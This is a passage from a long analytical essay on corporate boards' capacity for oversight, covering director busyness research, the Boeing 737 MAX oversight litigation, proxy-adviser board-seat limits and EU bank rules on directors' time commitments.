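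Technical difficulty here means how hard it is for an intelligent outsider to tell whether a product is safe and whether the managers' account of it is right. A conglomerate that owns hotels, an insurer and paper mills in twenty countries is complex by most of the researchers' measures, though a director with a general business background can follow each part. The directors of a debt-free company that makes one model of heart pump in one factory may have no idea whether a change to the pump's software is dangerous, even though most of the same measures would class the company as simple. Research spending comes closest to capturing technical difficulty, but a company can spend very little on software that nobody on its board understands.

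### Which companies gain from larger boards and from insiders

Coles and colleagues found that the link between board size and company value depends on how complex the company is. As board size rose, Tobin's q rose at complex companies and fell at simple ones, and the number of outside directors accounted for the pattern. Complex companies also had larger boards with more outside directors. Before 2008, much of the evidence had suggested that companies with small boards were worth more, perhaps because large boards are hard to coordinate and tempt directors to free-ride. An early draft of the study, described in the blog post *Does size matter?* (2004), used 2,740 company-years from 1992 to 1998 and had the same result for companies with several lines of business or high debt.

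The result for insiders is more relevant to technical companies. Coles and colleagues found some evidence that research-intensive companies had a higher share of insiders on their boards, and that Tobin's q rose with that share at these companies. Their explanation is that insiders know things about the company that outsiders don't. This fits Fama and Jensen's idea that detailed knowledge is hard to pass on, and it suggests that replacing insiders with independent outsiders has a downside where such knowledge matters most.

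Both results come from comparing companies that chose their own boards, so selection is a problem here too. A founder-led technology company, for example, might have a high market value and several founders on its board without either causing the other.

Loughran, McDonald and Yang's newer study has the same limitation but is much larger, covering more than 75,000 company-years from 1995 to 2022. Companies whose reports used more of the 53 words again had larger boards, mainly because they had more outside directors. But companies with a lot of financial or legal complexity tended to have smaller boards, while those with more of the other four kinds tended to have larger ones. Larger boards were associated with higher company value where accounting, hedging or organisation was complex, and with lower value where the complexity was financial. The professors suggest that financial and legal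 matters need close, confidential monitoring by a few people, whereas the other kinds of complexity need a wide range of advice.

Technical difficulty could favour either a small board or a large one. Judging whether an aircraft is safe is a monitoring task, which would favour a few directors who study the subject in depth. But it may also take expertise in software, human factors and manufacturing, and one person rarely has all three. A larger board has more total hours and a wider range of skills, but each new director still needs just as many hours to learn the company.

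### Where information is expensive for outsiders

The earlier example, in which a long learning period left a director little time for useful oversight, used invented numbers. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested the underlying idea on real companies. They found that adding outside directors improved performance where information about the company was easy to acquire and worsened it where information was hard to acquire.

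Duchin and colleagues used a change in American law to get around companies' freedom to choose their boards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a listed company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges then required a majority of independent directors on the whole board. In a 2007 draft, the researchers report that 36% of the companies in their sample did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000. Over the next five years, these companies raised their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the rest. The researchers then examined whether the increase in outside directors due to the rule was associated with better or worse performance.

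To measure how hard it is for outsiders to learn about a company, they used stock analysts' forecasts of its earnings. They assumed that a company is harder to understand if few analysts follow it, if their forecasts turn out to be far from the actual earnings, or if the analysts disagree with one another. They combined these three measures into an index.

The extra outside directors had no clear effect on average across all companies. But when the researchers took information costs into account, they found large effects in opposite directions. The table gives the draft's estimates for a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of outside directors, which means replacing one insider with an outsider on a board of ten.

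| Cost of information for outsiders | Return on assets | Tobin's q | Share returns, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up 2.9 points | Up 19% | Up 88 points |
| High | Down 3.9 points | Down 31% | Down 69 points |

These numbers are too big to take literally. Return on assets in the sample averaged about 15%, so the estimates imply that replacing one director in ten would have raised it to about 18% at a company that outsiders find easy to understand. Hauser's estimate for freeing a director from a seat elsewhere was 0.3 percentage points, which was already surprisingly large. The draft also estimates that switching from an insider-majority board to an outsider-majority board raised share returns by 387 percentage points at companies with low information costs. The published version may have different figures but keeps the same main finding.

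The method also assumes that breaking the new rule in 2000 affected a company's later performance only through its board. This is doubtful because a stock market boom ended that year, and companies with unpredictable earnings may have had further to fall. A larger fall across all such companies wouldn't produce the result, because the method compares companies that had to change their boards with companies that didn't. But if the unpredictable companies that had to change were also more overvalued than those that didn't, the fall in their value would look like harm from outside directors.

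The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. It was the same for all three measures of information cost, and it has a plausible explanation, which is that an outsider who knows little about a company may block a good plan or approve a bad one. Companies also seem to have acted as if they knew this, at least in the 1990s. In 1996, the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points lower at companies with high information costs than at those with low costs. By 2005, the gap was 2.0 points. New rules and pressure from investors had probably pushed boards towards outsiders, whether or not those outsiders could easily learn the business.

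The measure still reflects little about engineering complexity. Analysts forecast earnings, and a company can have very predictable earnings and a product that few people understand. By this index, a large aircraft manufacturer that many analysts follow would probably count as easy to understand, even if none of them could explain its flight-control software.

### Overload within one board

A director can run short of time without holding any other board seat. American boards usually have audit, compensation and nominating committees, and the stock exchanges want independent directors to staff them. On a board with five or six independent directors, most will have to serve on more than one committee.

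Faleye and colleagues call an independent director internally busy if the director sits on at least two of these three committees, and a board internally busy if most of its independent directors are. They studied 10,636 company-years from 1998 to 2006 at S&P 1500 companies, excluding banks and utilities. In this sample, 57% of boards were internally busy, while about 22% were busy in the usual sense of having directors with many seats on other boards.

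Internally busy boards were better monitors. After a one-standard-deviation fall in share returns relative to the market, the chance that the chief executive would be replaced rose by 3.3 percentage points at companies with these boards, compared with 1.2 points at the others. Pay beyond what the company's size, performance and risk would predict was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and managers made less use of discretionary accounting adjustments that can make profits look better. Fich and Shivdasani found almost the opposite for directors who were busy elsewhere. A director who takes on a second committee spends the extra hours on the same company, rather than on another one, and may learn more about it.

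Internally busy boards gave worse advice. Faleye and colleagues looked at 776 acquisitions worth at least $150 million. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares did about 1.5 percentage points worse if its board was internally busy, and investors were almost ten percentage points less likely to react favourably. Companies with internally busy boards also had a lower Tobin's q, by 0.11, or about 5% of the average. The gap was 0.12 at companies that scored high on the researchers' complexity index and 0.02 at those that scored low.

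Their explanation is that directors decide roughly how much time to give each company, so extra committee work leaves less time for their other work there. Directors may also put compliance first because they fear lawsuits. The hours American directors report are consistent with this. In the earlier breakdown of an American director's year, the audit and nominating committees together take about 115 hours. A director who sits on both spends nearly half the year's hours on them, leaving the rest for everything else, including strategy and products.

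Causation could run the other way, since a company in trouble might give its independent directors more committee work, and the trouble would then explain its low value. Faleye and colleagues addressed this by using each company's committee assignments from 1998, or soon afterwards, to predict its value in later years, and got similar results. They accept that they can't rule out reverse causation entirely. The test helps, but it isn't decisive because a weak company can stay weak for eight years.

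One possible remedy for an internally busy board is to keep at least one independent director off all three committees. In the same regression, companies with internally busy boards had a Tobin's q about 0.10 lower, and companies with at least one such director had a q about 0.09 higher. The benefit was detectable only for directors who had been on the board for more than a year, which makes sense if a director needs both free time and knowledge of the company to be useful.

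None of the three committees is mainly responsible for product safety. The study's finding of better monitoring therefore applies to accounts, pay and appointments, and product safety could easily be among the things that get less attention. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* raises a related concern, that independent directors who spend more time on committees without managers may have fewer chances to question them.

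A safety committee would make the shortage of directors worse unless the board grew. The median board in Faleye and colleagues' sample had nine members, about six of them independent, and each independent director sat on about one and a half of the main committees, which makes roughly nine committee places for six people. A three-member safety committee would raise the total to twelve, or two per director. Adding two independent directors would bring the average back to one and a half. The need to fill committee places is perhaps the best practical reason for a technically complex company to have a larger board, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of Tobin's q.

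### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight off Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, proceed.

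The legal test came from *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about an ice-cream maker, in which Strine held that directors must at least "try" to set up a board-level reporting system. The law firm Jones Day (2019) thought the decision restated existing law more than it changed it, with emphasis on "mission critical" issues. Aircraft safety is clearly mission critical for an aircraft manufacturer.

The shareholders' complaint drew on board minutes and papers obtained through their right to inspect company records. According to the complaint, no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety before the first crash. The audit committee dealt with risk, but not with aircraft safety specifically. The board set aside no regular time to discuss safety and didn't require managers to report on it. Managers sometimes mentioned safety when they chose to, but what they told the board was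 mostly favourable or about business strategy, and they didn't pass on the warnings they received.

According to the shareholders, the board also reacted slowly to the Lion Air crash. The directors first spoke as a group 25 days later, on 23 November, in an optional telephone call. They first formally discussed the crash at their regular meeting in mid-December, seven weeks after it happened. In February 2019 they decided to put off an internal investigation until regulators had completed theirs. The board did not set up a committee to examine how Boeing designed and built its aircraft until after the second crash.

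The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that these were two legally separate failures. Before October 2018 the board had allegedly set up no system for overseeing safety, and between the crashes it had allegedly ignored warnings. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives. Fortune (2021) quotes her as saying it was the board that had failed to "make any good faith effort to implement and oversee a board-level system" for safety.

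Zurn was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, so, as in the Blue Bell case, she had to accept the shareholders' version of disputed facts. If the company's records contained no sign of a safety discussion, she could infer that none had taken place. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a claim deserves a trial, but minutes are brief, and directors may have discussed safety without anyone writing it down. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the ruling rested on a partial record and said they were confident the full record would support them. The parties settled, so no court decided who was right. Zurn approved the terms at the hearing recorded in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million.

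If the allegations were broadly accurate, Boeing's directors lacked an agenda and a reporting system at least as much as they lacked time. A half-hour safety report at each of eight board meetings a year would have taken four hours, less than 2% of the time an American director spends on a board seat in an average year. Directors don't need engineering training or the ability to read code to ask what happens if one sensor fails. But somebody has to tell them that the software exists and relies on a sensor, and according to the complaint, nobody at Boeing was obliged to do so.

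Half an hour with a report written by managers may be just enough time for directors to feel reassured. Checking the report takes longer, because directors have to read the test results behind it, talk to engineers who didn't write it, and follow up when the answers don't match. A committee that did this might well need more than the roughly 45 hours a year that a nominating committee takes. The delay after the Lion Air crash also seems partly due to directors' limited availability, though the records can't show whether they were too busy to meet sooner or didn't think they needed to.

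The same judge, by then on the Delaware Supreme Court, also decided the case over Boeing's door plug, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, note that she dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the shareholders can't bring them again. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the records this time showed that the board had carried out dedicated monitoring and agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

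By 2024 the board seems to have had much of what the plaintiffs said was missing in the first complaint, but a panel still came off an aircraft in flight. Better oversight may have prevented other accidents, which would leave no trace. Or the board may have built a system that was good enough to satisfy a court but not to find a fault on the factory floor. The two rulings don't show which is right, because the judge was deciding whether directors had acted in bad faith, and nobody knows what would have happened at Boeing without the changes.

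### Other technically difficult companies

The legal duty carries over most directly, at least to companies incorporated in Delaware. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) describe *Boeing* as one of a series of cases in which Delaware judges let product safety claims against independent directors go forward. The test is not specific to aircraft or food, so any board whose company could kill people through a defect should be able to say which directors monitor the danger, when they discuss it and what managers have to tell them.

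The limits on committee time also apply to frontier AI developers, since they depend only on the number of directors and their available hours. A company that adds a demanding subject to its board's work must add directors, have them work longer hours, or take time from other subjects.

The claim that outside directors are less useful at technically complex companies is based on an analogy. Duchin and colleagues showed something similar for companies whose earnings are hard to forecast, and a product that is hard to understand seems likely to cause a similar problem. But none of these researchers measured how long an outsider takes to understand a technology, or whether companies have fewer accidents when their boards have more time or more engineers.

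Boeing is also an easier case than some. Aviation has government certification, long experience of accidents and public investigations that usually establish why an aircraft crashed, so a board can ask for incident counts and know roughly what they mean. At AI developers, specialists disagree about what the tests measure, and a reporting system may pass their disagreement on to the directors unresolved. Considering it probably takes directors more time than reading a report on a known hazard, though the Boeing case doesn't show how much more.

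A board could add more insiders, as research-intensive companies tend to do, to bring in people who already understand the technology. But these are often the people whose work the board is supposed to check, and at Boeing, according to the complaint, the managers who had the warnings didn't pass them on. A board could instead recruit an outside director with the right technical background, or pay for a specialist who reports to the directors and whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Either would cut the time the other directors need to learn the subject, but they would still need time to read the specialist's work and decide what to do when the specialist and the chief executive disagreed.

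## Board-seat limits set by proxy advisers and investors

A large fund can own shares in thousands of companies, many of which hold their annual meetings in the same few months of spring. Its staff can't look closely at every director who stands for election, so funds buy research and voting advice from proxy advisers. ISS and Glass Lewis together control more than 90% of the American market for this advice, according to a Justice Department estimate cited in *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman. Many shareholders will therefore learn of it if either adviser decides that a director has too many board seats.

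Before a company's annual meeting, a proxy adviser counts each candidate's board seats from public filings. If a candidate has more seats than the adviser's limit, the adviser recommends that its clients vote against that person, or withhold their votes where the ballot has no "against" option. Clients don't have to follow the recommendation.

Directors seldom lose their seats over a poor shareholder vote. Many American companies elect directors by plurality, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Others require a majority, but a director who falls short usually offers to resign, and the board decides whether to accept.

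According to Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules as of August 2026, if more than half the votes go against a director and the company doesn't address the reason, ISS may recommend voting against that director, some committee members or the whole board at the next election. An overboarded director can avoid this by giving up a seat, preferably before the vote.

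### ISS's limits and which seats it counts

ISS recommends voting against a director who sits on more than five public company boards. For the chief executive of a public company, the limit is three, including their own company's board. These limits apply to American companies, and ISS has others elsewhere.

ISS counts a subsidiary as a separate board if the subsidiary's own shares are publicly traded. Suppose a chief executive sits on the board of her own company, two listed subsidiaries and one unrelated company. The parent owns 60% of one subsidiary and 40% of the other. Her total is four, one over the limit. According to Weil, ISS won't recommend against her at the parent or the 60% subsidiary, which the parent controls, but may do so at the 40% subsidiary and the unrelated company. This seems sensible, because few shareholders would want to remove a chief executive from her own board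 for being too busy. Any votes against her would then come from shareholders of the companies that get her remaining time.

The stricter limit covers only chief executives of public companies. Under the rules Weil describes, the chief financial officer of a listed manufacturer and the head of a large private company may each hold five seats, even though both have full-time jobs.

Both limits are loose compared with the definitions researchers use. In most studies, a director counts as busy at three seats, while ISS objects to an ordinary director only at six. A board whose outside directors all held five seats would satisfy ISS, yet it would be about as busy as any board in the research. None of the studies of busy directors shows that harm begins at the sixth seat. Hauser found that companies did better after a merger abolished one of a director's other seats, and the benefit was not confined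 to directors with six. The limit of five looks more like a convention that investors and companies can both tolerate than an estimate of how many seats a person can handle.

ISS also has a rule based on directors' conduct. It recommends voting against directors who attend less than 75% of their board and committee meetings. If a board meets eight times a year and a director's one committee meets five times, the director can miss three of the 13 meetings but not four. ISS makes an exception for illness and family emergencies if the company discloses the reason, but its list of exceptions doesn't include a clash with another company's board meeting.

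When a director holds too many board seats, ISS recommends votes against only that director, whereas for chronic absence without a good reason it may also recommend votes against committee members or the whole board. A nominating committee that recruited someone with five other seats therefore faces no penalty under the seat limit, although it was in the best position to ask how much time the person had.

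### Why ISS kept its limits for 2026

ISS asked investors and companies about seat limits in 2025. In the consultation document for its 2026 policies, ISS (2025) reported that investors strongly preferred stricter limits, while companies and other non-investors wanted boards to have more flexibility. ISS left its limits unchanged.

ISS gave mostly practical reasons. Many of its limits follow national governance codes, so they differ by country, and a single global standard would conflict with some of those codes. ISS also mentioned possible unintended consequences but did not specify them. One possibility is that a strict limit in a small market could create a shortage of experienced directors and force companies to appoint people who know less.

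These are good reasons not to impose one limit on every country, but they are weaker as a defence of the American limits, because ISS could lower the figure in one market and leave the others alone. Its clients are investors, and investors had told it what they wanted. But stating a preference in a survey commits an investor to nothing, and a fund that really wants a limit of four can already adopt one for its own votes. ISS said it would keep studying the subject, and in the following weeks it invited further comments on its approach to overboarding.

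The same consultation proposed a small change to how ISS classifies very highly paid non-executive directors. In many markets outside the United States, ISS had sometimes classed them as executives, on the theory that large pay was a sign of an undisclosed executive job. This could distort the overboarding assessment, since executives generally face tighter limits. ISS proposed to treat them instead as non-executives who are not independent, unless there was clear evidence that they had executive duties. The new label is probably more accurate, but it makes it easier for these directors to hold other seats, even though a company that pays a chair several times the usual fee may well expect several times the usual hours.

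For 2027, ISS again began with a survey. Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, reports that 141 investors and investor groups and 112 companies and other non-investors responded. The main findings it lists, published on 7 October 2026, concern directors' tenure, executive pay, half-yearly reporting and the disclosure of nature-related risks, but not seat limits. Investors and non-investors showed their familiar division on tenure. Among investors, 64% thought long service should count in judging whether a director is independent, while 74% of non-investors thought it should not and that the board's own judgement was enough.

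ISS revised its guidelines for 2027 in November 2026. Hübner (2026) reported in *Aktionärsberater ISS will Präsenz-HV mindestens alle drei Jahre* that ISS had taken a tougher line on German companies that hold shareholder meetings only online. The report doesn't cover seat limits, so it doesn't show whether the limits of five and three will still apply to meetings from 1 February 2027. A large change would be a little surprising, because the subject seems to have been a minor part of that year's survey.

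### Investors' own limits

Large fund managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street write their own voting policies and follow them over an adviser's recommendation when they vote. FTI Consulting, which advises companies on dealing with shareholders, notes that some investors' overboarding policies are stricter than the advisers'. A director with five seats can therefore meet ISS's limit and still lose the votes of several big shareholders.

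Investors can also judge each director individually instead of setting a fixed limit. ISS-Corporate's *Proxy Season 2026* says that some investors consider a director's role on the board together with their other commitments. This lets them distinguish a retired executive with five undemanding seats from someone who chairs three audit committees. But they need to know how much time the director's commitments take, and their main source is the company that nominated the director. Companies rarely say that their own nominee is short of time. A fixed limit is crude, but a company can't argue its way around it, and an analyst covering hundreds of meetings can apply it quickly.

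### How the limits affect votes

Probably very few directors exceed ISS's limit of five. In the 1995 data that Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard used, 5.5% of directors held three or more seats at companies in the sample, so the share with six or more must have been smaller. Elaine Chao, who left six boards to join the cabinet in 2001, would have exceeded the limit by one.

ISS-Corporate, a sister business of ISS that sells governance advice to companies, examined the 2026 director elections in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. It found that shareholder support tended to fall as a director's number of public company seats rose, and that the largest fall was for chief executives on four or more boards.

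Four seats is one more than ISS's limit for chief executives, which suggests that its recommendations matter. But funds may have decided for themselves that a chief executive with three outside seats has too little time, and might have voted the same way without ISS. Both explanations are probably true. If ISS changed the limit, comparing votes on similar chief executives before and after would help researchers separate the two.

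The general decline is easier to interpret. If every shareholder followed ISS, directors with four or five seats would get as much support as directors with one, and support would drop only at six. A decline that begins earlier fits FTI Consulting's observation that some investors have lower limits. It may also reflect other differences between directors with many seats and those with few. For example, directors with many seats tend to serve at larger companies, where shareholders might be more demanding.

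Voting results probably understate the effect of the limits, because directors who give up a seat before the election or turn down a sixth seat never appear in them as overboarded. Directors who give up a seat will probably choose their least prestigious one, so the limit may help the larger companies they serve while a small one has to find a replacement.

### What five seats add up to

American directors report spending an average of 242 hours a year on a public company seat, so five seats take 1,210 hours. NACD's figure is more than 300 hours per seat. The table uses both figures and compares the totals with a 2,000-hour working year.

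| Public company seats | At 242 hours each | At 300 hours each | Share of a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 | 300 | 12–15% |
| 3 | 726 | 900 | 36–45% |
| 5 | 1,210 | 1,500 | 61–75% |
| 6 | 1,452 | 1,800 | 73–90% |

Deloitte's British estimate of 35 to 45 days per seat gives a higher total for five seats, 175 to 225 days a year, which is close to a full-time job. A retired director could manage any of these totals. A chief executive who uses the full ISS allowance has two outside seats, which take 484 hours a year, or about nine hours a week on top of running a company.

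The multiplication assumes that a director with five seats spends the average amount of time on each. The totals therefore roughly indicate how many hours the seats would require at that average, but they don't measure how many hours directors with five seats work.

Averages also understate the workload during a crisis, when a director's time matters most. Five seats at 242 hours a year each come to about 23 hours a week. If one company has a crisis that needs another 20 hours a week, the director works 43 hours, which a retired person can manage for a while. If two companies have such a crisis at once, the total is 63. A financial crash or a pandemic can put several of a director's companies in crisis together, and a limit based on ordinary years leaves little room for that.

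### What the count leaves out

Only seats on public company boards count toward ISS's limits, so a seat at a privately held AI developer, however large, wouldn't add to a director's total. Roles at charities, universities and government advisory bodies don't count either, and a full-time job counts only if it is as chief executive of a public company.

The next table applies the survey averages to four invented directors. It assumes that any full-time job takes 2,000 hours a year, a private company seat 148 and a charity seat 138. The 2,000-hour figure is low for a senior executive.

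| Director | Seats ISS counts | Over the limit? | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired executive with six public company seats | 6 | Yes | 1,452 |
| Chief executive of a listed company with two outside seats | 3 | No | 2,484 |
| Professor with one public company seat, three private company seats and a charity | 1 | No | 2,824 |
| Finance chief of a listed company with five outside seats | 5 | No | 3,210 |

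The only person over the limit has the lightest workload of the four. The finance chief is an extreme case, since an employer would probably object long before the fifth seat. The professor is less unusual, and ISS would treat her the same as a retired person with one board seat and no other work.

Work at start-ups is especially hard to capture in a count of board seats. A founder may spend seventy hours a week on a company with twelve employees, and an investor may sit on the boards of eight young companies that each need little time until they run short of money, but none of this appears in the total. If one of those companies lists its shares, the investor's count rises by one that day, although the investor already knew the business well and had probably been working on the listing for months. If a private buyer takes a listed company off the market, the count falls for the directors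 who stay on, even though they may have just as much to do.

The limits also count every role on a public company's board equally. Deloitte estimates that an outside director who chairs a committee spends 45 to 50 days a year on that company. According to Weil's summary, ISS would not consider someone who chairs a committee at each of five companies overboarded, although that person would need 225 to 250 days a year for the work, which is more than most people work in a year.

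An adviser could fix some of this by counting a chair as two seats, or by applying the limit for chief executives to anyone with a full-time executive job. Companies already publish the facts needed to do this. Private boards and university posts are harder to account for because disclosure about them is patchy.

### The campaign against proxy advisers

The proxy advisers that set these limits have been under attack in the United States since 2025, mainly from Republican politicians who object to their advice on environmental and social issues. A&O Shearman describes pressure from several federal agencies and states.

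The federal government lost its simplest means of controlling proxy advisers on 1 July 2025, when an appeals court in Washington held that voting advice is not a "solicitation" of shareholders' votes. The SEC, the American securities regulator, therefore couldn't regulate the advice under its solicitation rules. In November the FTC, which enforces competition law, opened an antitrust investigation into both firms. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, which directed the SEC to consider whether proxy advisers should register as investment advisers and whether investors who follow the same advice might legally be acting as a group. It also directed the Labor Department to examine the advisers' duties to pension savers, and the FTC, with the Justice Department, to look into possible breaches of competition law.

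In April 2026 the Labor Department said that advisers whose recommendations reach workplace pension plans may owe those plans the strict duties of a fiduciary. Those that do could be sued if their advice served aims other than the savers' financial interests. On 5 August the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had told ISS that it did not then intend to challenge the firm's business under competition law. ISS can no longer rely on the letter, and private parties may find it easier to sue, but the withdrawal does not mean that ISS broke the law.

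Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires proxy advisers to disclose when they rely on "nonfinancial factors" and to send critical recommendations to the company and clients at the same time. Indiana, Kansas, Kentucky and Oklahoma passed similar laws in 2026. ISS and Glass Lewis argue that these laws violate their freedom of speech, partly because advice that agrees with management is exempt from the disclosure requirements. Judges have blocked the laws in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma pending final decisions.

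The campaign could weaken seat limits even though they aren't its target. Boards nominate their own directors, so a recommendation against an overboarded director is nearly always a recommendation against management, which triggers the duties under the state laws. An adviser might decide that a few hundred votes on busy directors aren't worth the paperwork and legal risk, or might raise its limits to avoid the argument.

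Seat limits, however, are much easier to defend on financial grounds than most of the advice the politicians dislike. An adviser could cite Hauser's study of mergers, or the fall in company value that Masulis and Zhang found when directors were distracted. This research supports the general idea that directors' time matters to shareholders, but it would be less useful for explaining to a court why the limit is five rather than four or seven.

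Competition law could be the bigger problem. If regulators see two dominant proxy advisers with standard rules as a way for investors to coordinate, the advisers' obvious response is to drop those rules. Glass Lewis is already moving away from standard rules, though it gives other reasons.

### Glass Lewis's move away from a single policy

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop publishing one standard set of recommendations. The change was originally planned for 2027, according to Skadden's *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* (2025). Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026) now gives September 2027 as the start date. The standard policy stays in place for the 2027 season, and Lynn (2026), a lawyer who writes about securities regulation, reports that Glass Lewis planned only limited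 changes to it. Meridian, an executive pay consultancy, calculates that companies whose financial year matches the calendar year won't be affected until spring 2028.

Clients will then choose among four sets of guidelines. Business Fundamentals is the most lenient towards companies that have earned good returns. Foundational Governance applies ordinary governance standards throughout. Global Stewardship adds more on environmental and social risks, and Sustainability Focused adds the most. Glass Lewis attributes the change to growing differences between investors, particularly American and European ones, and to technology, including AI, that makes custom policies cheaper to run.

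Advisers to companies disagree about how much this will matter. Skadden expects votes to become less predictable. In *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026), Meridian expects little effect on director elections because most of Glass Lewis's clients already vote by custom policies. It also says the governance rules may turn out much the same in all four versions. Meridian's argument seems stronger for seat limits, which are not prominent among the differences Gunderson Dettmer describes. FTI Consulting says that management usually gets more support when investors' policies diverge, but that some investors will remain stricter on overboarding.

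Under Business Fundamentals, a company whose shareholder returns are in the top quarter of its peer group can earn a "High-Performing" label, which may exempt it from a particular governance standard. Glass Lewis has not finished the detailed guidelines, and the exemption may not cover seat limits. If it does, an overstretched director could keep these investors' support as long as the shares did well. That might be reasonable for an investor who cares only about returns, but high returns are poor evidence that a board is watching for a rare disaster.

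## Board-seat limits and time rules in law

Bank supervisors in the European Union can remove a director who holds too many board seats, while investors can only vote against the director and proxy advisers can only recommend that they do. Banks face unusually detailed rules on directors' time, largely because of the 2008 financial crisis. ESMA and EBA (2026), the EU's securities and banking authorities, say that inadequate board oversight contributed to the excessive risk-taking behind some of the bank failures.

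### Who passes and who fails under Article 91

Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), requires every bank director to commit enough time to do the job. Since July 2014, directors of significant banks have been limited to four non-executive seats, or one executive seat and two non-executive ones, including their seat at the bank. Whether a bank is significant depends on its size, its internal organisation and the complexity of its business. Directors who represent an EU country are exempt from the limit.

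Unlike ISS's limits, Article 91 covers seats at private companies as well as listed ones. It excludes seats at charities and other organisations without mainly commercial aims. All seats within one corporate group count as one seat. All seats at companies in which the bank has a qualifying holding, normally a stake of at least 10%, count as another. Under ESMA and EBA guidance, a combined seat is executive if any seat in it is executive.

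Suppose Anna is a candidate for the board of a significant bank. She would join the boards of the bank and two of its subsidiaries, which together count as one seat. She also sits on the boards of two companies in which the bank owns stakes of 15% and 20%, and these count together as a second seat. Her seats at a retailer and an insurer bring the total to four, and her seat at a charity doesn't count. She would therefore be within the limit while holding eight non-executive seats.

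Ben is chief executive of an engineering company and an outside director of a retailer and an energy company. If he joined the bank's board, he would have one executive seat and three non-executive ones, which is one non-executive seat more than Article 91 allows. The supervisor may let him join by authorising one additional non-executive seat, but it cannot authorise a second.

Treating Ben more strictly is reasonable, since he has a full-time job. The discount on Anna's related seats also has some basis. Ljungqvist and Raff found that extra work at one company could improve a director's monitoring of another when the two had a lot in common. But the discount is very large. Anna could join the board of a fourth company in the bank's group without changing her total, even though that company would have its own meetings and papers.

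The total can also depend on who is counting. If a director sits on the boards of two banks, and only the first has qualifying holdings in the director's other companies, the first bank may combine those seats while the second counts them separately. Someone asked the EBA what should happen in such a case when supervisors in different countries are involved.

### How supervisors assess time

Anna's four countable seats don't determine whether she has enough time. The EBA lists the 2021 joint guidelines as in force. According to the EBA (2026), a revised version will replace them, and the consultation on it closed on 26 May.

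Under the revised draft, a bank has to record how much time it expects each board position to take, including training, and tell the director. It should consider the director's other seats, including unpaid ones, along with travel, committee work and political activities. It must also keep a record of whether directors give enough time, using their preparation, attendance and participation in meetings as evidence. If a director takes on another job, the bank has to reassess them.

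The draft also covers emergencies, which seat limits don't account for. Directors should be able to do more work during a crisis, merger or restructuring, so a schedule that is full in a normal year is already a problem. When a director is absent for a long time, the bank should consider the effect on the other directors' workload. This fits the evidence from Falato and colleagues that a committee member's death can affect other companies where the surviving members serve.

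The European Central Bank (ECB) applies these ideas to the large banking groups it supervises directly, 114 of them in 2025. Its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* sets out the policy, and its *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (2026) explains how it works. A bank must send the ECB a list of all the candidate's positions, with the hours or days for each and the number of meetings. The candidate must declare that they have enough time for everything, and the bank must confirm that there is room for training and busy periods.

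The ECB then compares the figures with those for similar directors. It may ask for more information about someone who is within the legal limit but holds many positions in total, so Anna could expect questions. It also considers personal circumstances, such as a court case. It doesn't set a minimum number of days, and it decides each case separately.

This seems better than a seat limit alone, because it covers jobs, travel and committee work. Its main weakness is that it relies on numbers supplied by people who want the supervisor's approval.

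### The days that bank directors declare

The ECB has published averages from these applications twice, first for applications from 2018 and then for those from early 2022 to early 2025. The figures below are per year, except for the number of seats.

| Declared average | Outside directors, 2019 report | Outside directors, 2026 report | Chairs, 2019 report | Chairs, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
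| Days for the bank | 22.2 | 28 | 41.6 | 56.9 |
| Days for each board meeting held | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Seats of all kinds | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Days for all positions | 173 | 195.5 | 192 | 199.7 |

The 2026 report also gives an average of 64.2 days for chairs, without explaining why this differs from the 56.9 in the table. The ECB uses the 56.9 figure for its comparison with 2019.

Outside directors declared much more time at larger banks, averaging 30.3 days at banks with less than €2 billion in assets and 52.7 days at those with more than €100 billion. Directors also declared more time if they sat on committees or if their bank had a complex business model. The average for the smallest banks is higher than the overall average of 28 days, which is impossible if both figures cover the same set of directors. The ECB filtered its data separately for each chart, which may explain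 the discrepancy. Big banks probably do take much more time, but the exact number of days is less certain.

The average of 28 days also covers a wide range, from 10 to 60. A director who declares ten days for a bank whose board meets eight times has little more than a day for each meeting, including the reading, and no time for other board work. The ECB says a "non-negligible share" of directors still declare very little time, which it regards as a serious concern for many boards.

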